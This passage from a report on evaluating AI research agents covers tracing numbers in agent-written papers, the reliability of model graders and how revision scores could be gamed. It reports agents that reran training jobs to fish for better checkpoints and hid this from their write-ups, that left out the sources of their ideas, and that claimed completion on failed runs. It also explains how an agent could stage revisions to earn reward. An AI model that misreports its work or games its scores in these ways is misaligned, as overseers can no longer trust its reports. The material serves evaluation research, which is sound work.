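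Alfaqeeh and colleagues regard the pattern as poor record-keeping. They do not measure whether the errors tended to favour the agents' claims, which matters for assessing revision. An assessor could check this by replacing each misattributed number with the correct one and noting whether the agent's claim becomes stronger or weaker. Careless copying should produce errors in both directions. If nearly all the errors favour the agent's hypothesis, either carelessness is a poor explanation or the agent is checking only the numbers that count against its hypothesis.

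Automatically searching the agent's files for a reported number does not work as a test of whether the number is supported. In the labelled samples, this test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because a value from the wrong experiment still appears in the files. One paper reported 0.1000 as an encoder's result. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

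The researchers therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels on each matching entry. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values, and certifies the number only if the reported value matches better than all the altered ones. Of the 85 numbers it certified, annotators had labelled 78 as traceable. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also traceable, so an assessor should have a person check those rather than count them as errors.

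The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is based on only four papers because the files for many others were too large to process. Agents could avoid most of these errors by using a program to insert each value from the results file into the paper.

### True numbers, misleading reports

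An agent can report every number correctly and still mislead by choosing which runs to include. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. The target was to match the gains of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen this method.

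GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the gain after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements that fell outside the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents had rerun nearly identical training jobs, which makes a good score by chance more likely.

The logs show that both agents recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention reruns at all. Both agents also described their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect. The agents barely acknowledged the existing work that they had drawn on in their reasoning.

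Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A checker that traces numbers to files could have passed them, since the best score did come from the run that the agent reported. But the write-ups were misleading because they left out the reruns, which would change how a reader judged the scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. The case matters for assessing revision because the agents kept a claim of success that their own experiments did not support, and only the logs show this.

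Newer models' reports also differed from their run logs on the source of their ideas. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. The model built its method on a partial copy of that technique and searched the code for the technique's initials, but its report did not name the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the same technique, dropped it after several negative experiments, and then presented another change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to the score.

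Agents also overstate success in their closing messages. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in Claude Code, in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete. Another survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), describes an agent guided only by a prompt that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though verification confirmed none. Claimed and verified success matched when the system required verification before accepting a claim. Neither figure shows that the agents recognised their failure, because an agent that never noticed a fault would also report that it had finished.

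Some agents report disappointing results faithfully. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the main agents in their six-day runs had misrepresented their work. In five instances a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught every one before the final draft. The tasks may matter, since the agents in InnovationEval had a score to beat, while those of Kirgis and colleagues had to produce a paper, which could report a negative result. With so few runs in either study, the difference in reporting could also come from the models or their instructions.

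### Publishing the whole trajectory

If readers could see the whole course of a project, they would not have to trust the agent's summary. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose replacing the conventional paper with an Agent-Native Research Artifact. This package contains the claims and the reasoning behind them, the code, the raw results, and a graph of everything the researchers tried.

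The graph has separate entries for questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and pivots. A dead-end entry gives the hypothesis, how it failed and what the researchers learned. When a pivot overturns an earlier decision, the software updates the current claims, but the graph still contains the old reasoning and the reason for the change. For the invented run, the graph would contain the failed prediction about accuracy, and the claim about contracts would link to the analysis that produced it.

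A model compiles the graph from the conversation and tool outputs at the end of each working session, so the researchers don't have to write it. Because a model writes it, the graph can contain the same omissions and inventions as a report. The proposed review process notes whether a graph contains dead ends, as a sign that the record is genuine, but an agent could invent some. The assessor therefore still needs the underlying record of the agent's actions.

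Liu and colleagues tested how well an agent could answer questions from such packages. On 35 questions about failed approaches to seven machine-learning tasks, the agent was 81% accurate with the package and 16% accurate with a conventional write-up and code. The write-up did not contain the failures, so the comparison mainly shows how much a conventional paper leaves out.

The package also takes more effort to read when the questions are about failures. For these, the agent used an average of 139,000 tokens (pieces of text) per question with the package and 58,000 with the write-up, although the second figure is low partly because the agent soon gave up. For questions about the main results and methods, the agent used slightly fewer tokens with the package than with the paper. All the readers in this test were language models. People would find the package much harder to read, as Kirgis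 and colleagues did with the logs of their few runs.

Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent could turn the package into whatever form each reader wants. That would save time, but the reader would again depend on a summary that a model wrote.

A record of failures can also narrow what the next agent tries. On five open-ended programming and machine-learning tasks, Liu and colleagues gave one agent a record of earlier failed attempts and another agent only a write-up of the standard solution. The agent with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five. On one task, the agent without the record tried an approach that the record listed as a dead end. It first tried the approach after 19 minutes, dropped it when it failed, and tried it again more than five hours later.

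But the agent without the record finished ahead on two of the five tasks. On one of these, it redesigned the program around a compressed number format that appeared nowhere in the record, while the other agent kept to a design the record recommended. Each result comes from a single comparison, and with an older model, the agent with the record finished ahead on both tasks. Still, an entry marked "dead end" may rest on a weak test, and an agent that accepts it without checking the test will repeat the mistake of abandoning the idea too early. Each entry should therefore include the size of the test and its standard error.

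It would take less work to publish an ordinary paper with a table of every hypothesis. The table would show when the agent formed each hypothesis, how it tested it and what happened, with links to the relevant parts of the log. For the invented run, the table would have three rows. A reader could quickly see that the agent had expected a gain in accuracy and found none, and an assessor could follow the links to check that the table was complete.

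## Checking the graders and reporting a score

Kirgis and colleagues needed more than a hundred hours to read the logs of a handful of runs. Studies that count revisions across hundreds of logs therefore rely on a model grader, a language model that labels or scores another model's run. If the grader tends to mislabel logs, the revision rate will be wrong, and grading more logs will not correct it. The assessor should measure the grader's errors before reporting any rate based on its labels.

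### Agreement when nearly every label passes

Ríos-García and colleagues had three experts review Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels on 25 of their 626 logs. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was only 0.067. A prevalence-adjusted version of kappa was 0.853.

A small invented example produces the same pattern. Two experts check the same 100 labels. Both accept 94 of them, and each rejects three of the other six, so they never reject the same label. Their raw agreement is 94%. Kappa is

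κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each expert accepted labels at random at their own usual rate. Each accepts 97%, so by chance they would agree on 0.97² + 0.03² of the labels, or 94.18%. Kappa is then slightly negative, at −0.03. The prevalence-adjusted version sets chance agreement at one half regardless of how often the experts accept, which reduces the formula to 2p_o − 1, or 0.88. The last column of the table shows a different pair of experts with the same raw agreement.

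| | Few labels rejected | Half of labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 94 | 47 |
| Both reject | 0 | 47 |
| They disagree | 6 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Kappa | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The adjusted figure is the same in both columns because it only rescales raw agreement. The experts in the last column can clearly recognise a wrong label. The first column gives no evidence that its experts can, but six rejections are too few to rule it out.

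The low kappa is partly due to the rarity of wrong labels, as Ríos-García and colleagues say, but the experts also disagreed about how often the grader was wrong. Calculated from the percentages reported for each expert, one rejected about 95 of roughly 976 labels and links, and another rejected about five, with none in common. That puts the grader's error rate at about one in ten by the first expert's standard and one in 200 by the second's. The third expert agreed with the first somewhat better, with a kappa of about 0.2. The gap between the first two was widest for links, where the first rejected 13% and the second rejected one in 433. Links matter most for measuring revision, because "contradicts" and "updates to" determine whether a log counts as containing a revision.

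An assessor who faces this problem can plant wrong labels in the sample and see how many each expert catches.

### Reviewing labels and labelling blind

Reviewing a model's labels is a weaker check than labelling the same logs without seeing the model's labels. A reviewer may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen. Marking labels right or wrong also doesn't count the labels the model should have added, such as one for a contradiction it overlooked. In this study, experts had also used 50 logs to rewrite the grader's instructions until its output matched their reading, so their later agreement with it partly reflects that tuning.

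The review format also makes the grader look better than the experts. Ríos-García and colleagues report that the experts agreed with the grader on 95.7% of items, more often than they agreed with each other, and take this as a sign that its labels are as good as human ones. But in the invented example, each expert agrees with the grader on 97 labels and with the other expert on only 94, because the two experts object to different labels. These agreement rates would be the same even if every objection were correct.

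Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested a grader that decided whether a coding agent's log supported the claims in its report. They labelled 99 claims by hand without seeing the grader's verdicts.

| | Grader: supported | Grader: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The grader agreed with the human on 56% of claims, with a kappa of 0.185. Its errors mostly favoured the agent. It credited 37 of the 63 claims that the human had judged unsupported, but rejected only 7 of the 36 that the human had judged supported. An earlier round of coding had allowed "partial" as an answer, and 77% of judgements were "partial", so that round gave little evidence about the grader's accuracy. The paper does not report a second human coder for these claims, so some of the disagreement may be due to human error.

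Blind human labels need checking too. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced numbers in agents' papers to their sources, two annotators independently labelled 48 of the numbers without seeing the verdicts of the automatic checker being tested. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.75, rising to 0.89 after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. That annotator also relabelled 20 earlier numbers from scratch and gave 15 the same label as before. Given the same guide and evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 53 numbers for which the annotators had found no proper source.

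### Two graders with the same fault

A second model grader will not reveal a fault that both graders share. Zhang and Li had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol score runs from their altered-data experiment. They gave each grader the question, the benchmark's original answer, a condensed log and the agent's final answer, but did not mention that the data had been edited. For runs on reversed data, they calculated how often each grader scored a run that followed the evidence above one that did not, counting ties as half. Random scoring would give 0.5. The Claude grader got 0.12 and the GPT grader 0.10, so both usually gave the higher score to the run that had not followed the evidence.

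The two graders nevertheless agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89. This is another chance-corrected measure, on which 1 is perfect agreement. Both graders were marking against an answer that the reversed data no longer supported.

Zhang and Li then changed the prompt to say that matching the reference answer was not enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. The figures rose to 0.83 and 0.73, but the new prompt did not fix everything. On a separate genetics problem, an agent's estimate changed sign as the edited data required, but it was outside the accepted range before and after the edit. The Claude grader gave that run 2 out of 10 with the old prompt and 3 with the new one.

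No human checked these grades, but the researchers knew from the altered data which runs had followed the evidence, so the grades could be checked without human labels. Someone assessing revision can do the same with pairs of logs that contain the same contradiction, where the agent changes its experiments in the first log and carries on as before in the second. A grader that doesn't score the first log higher is unfit to assess revision.

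Hiding the correct answer from the grader also helps. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, give the example of an object hidden under one of four cups. After the agent lifts cups 1 and 3 and finds nothing, the right belief is "cup 2 or cup 4". A grader that knows the object is under cup 4 will give a higher mark to an agent that names only cup 4, even though that agent is guessing.

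Graders can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers from *Into the Unknown* with Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the benchmark's own grader, GPT-6 Astra. On the papers graded more than once, each grader repeated at least 93% of its own verdicts on individual criteria. But Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra passed six. The graders also ran in different scaffolds, so the model may not be the only cause.

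### A score from forty runs

To score revision, an assessor can use a probe, a task designed so that the sound response is known in advance. Suppose an agent gets 40 hypotheses, one per run, each about a different change to a language model. In 20 runs the hypothesis is false, and the first test is precise enough to show that the change does nothing. In the other 20 the hypothesis is true, but the first test is small and happens to show no gain. The agent can run a larger test in every run, so dropping a hypothesis after the small one is premature.

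The assessor records whether the agent gives up each hypothesis, judging by its later experiments and its conclusion. The score is the share of false hypotheses given up minus the share of true ones given up, the same method used for dead ends and promising lines.

| Agent | False hypotheses given up | True hypotheses given up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent under test | 14 of 20, or 70% (48% to 85%) | 8 of 20, or 40% (22% to 61%) | 30 points |
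| One that always quits | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One that never quits | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| One that tosses a coin | About 50% | About 50% | About 0 |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Statisticians call this kind of difference Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for judging graders because it does not depend on how common each kind of case is, so using 30 false hypotheses and 10 true ones would not change an agent's expected score.

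The assessor has to define "giving up" the same way for false and true hypotheses. If narrowing a false hypothesis counts as giving it up, but only dropping a true one counts, an agent that narrows every hypothesis scores 100 points without weighing any evidence.

A score that counts only how often models correct wrong answers can rank them in the wrong order. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, had models answer 327 questions and then showed them challenges from other models. When the model's own answer was wrong and the challenger's was right, Gemma-2 9B ended on the right answer 93% of the time and Qwen3-8B 84%. When the model's own answer was right and the challenger's was wrong, Gemma lost the right answer 75% of the time and Qwen 47%. Subtracting the second rate from the first puts Qwen ahead, with 37 points to Gemma's 18. An earlier study of self-correction,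 *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also counted changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong.

With only forty runs, the 95% interval for the 30-point score extends from about −1 to 54, so the result does not quite rule out that the agent's decisions to quit are unrelated to the evidence. About 80 runs of each kind would narrow the margin to 15 points either way. The runs should cover different problems, because rerunning one problem 80 times mostly shows how the agent handles that problem.

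### Allowing for the grader's errors

If a model grader decides whether the agent gave up each claim, its errors will usually shrink the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Such a grader would recognise 90% of the runs in which the agent gave up its claim and 70% of those in which it did not. It would report about 72% where the true rate is 70%, and 54% where the true rate is 40%. The score, which is the difference between the two rates, would fall from 30 points to 18. In general, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.6 here.

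An assessor who knows the two error rates can recover the true rate:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the reported 54%, this gives (0.54 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 40%. In practice, the assessor has to estimate the grader's error rates from logs that people have labelled, and the final interval should include the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with the grader in this example and a reported rate of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled cases, even if the grader scores an unlimited number of logs.

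The correction can make a comparison worse if the grader's errors differ between agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The grader's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison in the case study, correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on one model's answers gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

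One agent may announce each change of mind, while another changes its experiments without comment. A grader that relies on announcements will miss more of the second agent's revisions, so the assessor needs human-labelled logs from both agents to check the grader.

### What to report separately

Along with the score, the assessor should report the opportunities to revise, the responses, the decisions to quit and the faithfulness of the agent's report, because a developer can't work out what to fix from a score of 30 points alone. The table shows these for the invented agent.

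| Measure | Result in the forty runs |
|---|---|
| Opportunities to revise | 20 precise results against false hypotheses |
| Responses | The agent gave up the claim after 14, acknowledged 4 and carried on, and never mentioned 2 |
| Decisions to quit | It dropped 8 of 20 true hypotheses after a weak test, with a larger test affordable |
| Faithfulness of the report | It gave up 22 claims in all and disclosed 15 of them |

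In a probe, the assessor sets the number of opportunities to revise a hypothesis, but in open-ended research that number depends on what the agent tests. Faithfulness needs to be reported separately because, if it were averaged with the other scores, an agent could make up for ignoring evidence by writing a candid report.

The assessor should also report the agent's starting belief in each hypothesis. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's runs, the agent refuted only hypotheses in which its starting belief was 0.7 or below, and a count of refutations alone would not show this.

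Finally, the assessor should name the grader and publish its prompt and its error rates for each agent, measured against blind human labels. Without such labels, the grader's verdicts can help a person choose which logs to read, but they can't support a published rate.

### If the score becomes a training target

Ríos-García and colleagues suggest that their framework could supply training signals for the reasoning process. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce more of the kinds of attempts that score well. A raw revision rate would be a poor score, because an agent can raise it without getting better at revising. It can propose hypotheses it expects to fail, test them, and clearly state that it has changed its mind when it drops them. The contradictions in the log would be genuine, and a grader would count every dropped hypothesis as a revision.

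There seems to be no published case of a research agent learning to do this, but related training has produced similar behaviour. Abbasloo and Cheng found that models trained only on the correctness of their final answers increasingly discarded a correct answer and then recovered it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes an agent that earned separate rewards for good behaviours and for correct answers. Late in training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

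The guide's remedy is to reward the behaviours only when the answer is correct. This would stop an agent from earning those rewards with a wrong answer, but an agent could still stage revisions by dropping three hypotheses it never took seriously and then reporting the right answer.

In Abbasloo and Cheng's own training method, the model answers, argues against its answer, rules on that argument and answers again. It gets 1 point for a correct first answer, 0.4 for a correct ruling and normally 1 for a correct final answer. A correct final answer gets 2 points if both the first answer and the answer proposed in the argument were wrong. The model loses 0.5 points for giving up a correct answer or refusing a valid correction. A model that is right throughout therefore scores 2.4, as does one that starts wrong and finds the right answer without help from the argument. Starting wrong on purpose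 can't raise the score and may lower it, but a slightly larger bonus for recovery would let a model score more that way.

The forty-run probe is hard to game because the assessor chooses the hypotheses, so the agent cannot add easy ones. If the agent chose its own, it could raise the first rate by including hypotheses that should be rejected, without changing the second rate, and scoring the difference between the two would no longer prevent gaming. Tests that change the evidence midway through a run are also hard to game, because the agent has to give up a claim in one branch and keep it in the other, so the same response cannot earn credit in both. Both kinds of test fail if the agent learns to recognise them, so the assessor needs fresh cases with no traces of editing.

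Rewarding actions instead of words also helps. Sin and colleagues trained agents in simulated puzzles where the software could calculate exactly which answers the evidence still allowed. The reward depended on whether that evidence justified each action, not on the agent's stated belief. In the cups example, answering "cup 4" with two cups still possible scored about −7 whether or not the object was there, while lifting another cup scored close to zero. Before training, the agents answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own stated belief still listed several possibilities. Training cut this to between 0.1% and 2.2%. An agent can't earn this reward by saying it has changed its mind, but the method needs a simulator that can calculate the correct belief, which isn't available in real research.

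If the assessor eventually learns which hypotheses were true, scoring the agent's recorded probabilities can discourage it from staging changes of mind. The Brier score penalises an agent by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose an agent has good grounds for a probability of 0.1 but records 0.8 so that dropping the hypothesis will look like a serious change of mind. Its expected penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.58. The developer should not add a bonus for large drops in belief, because the agent could then improve its overall score with at least a small exaggeration.

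Labels that a grader assigns from the agent's prose are the easiest to game, because the agent writes the prose. Labels based on the action record are harder to game, because the agent has to use part of its budget to stage experiments. It is safer to train on the accuracy of the agent's conclusions and stated probabilities, and to keep the revision score for testing the agent afterwards on problems it has not seen.
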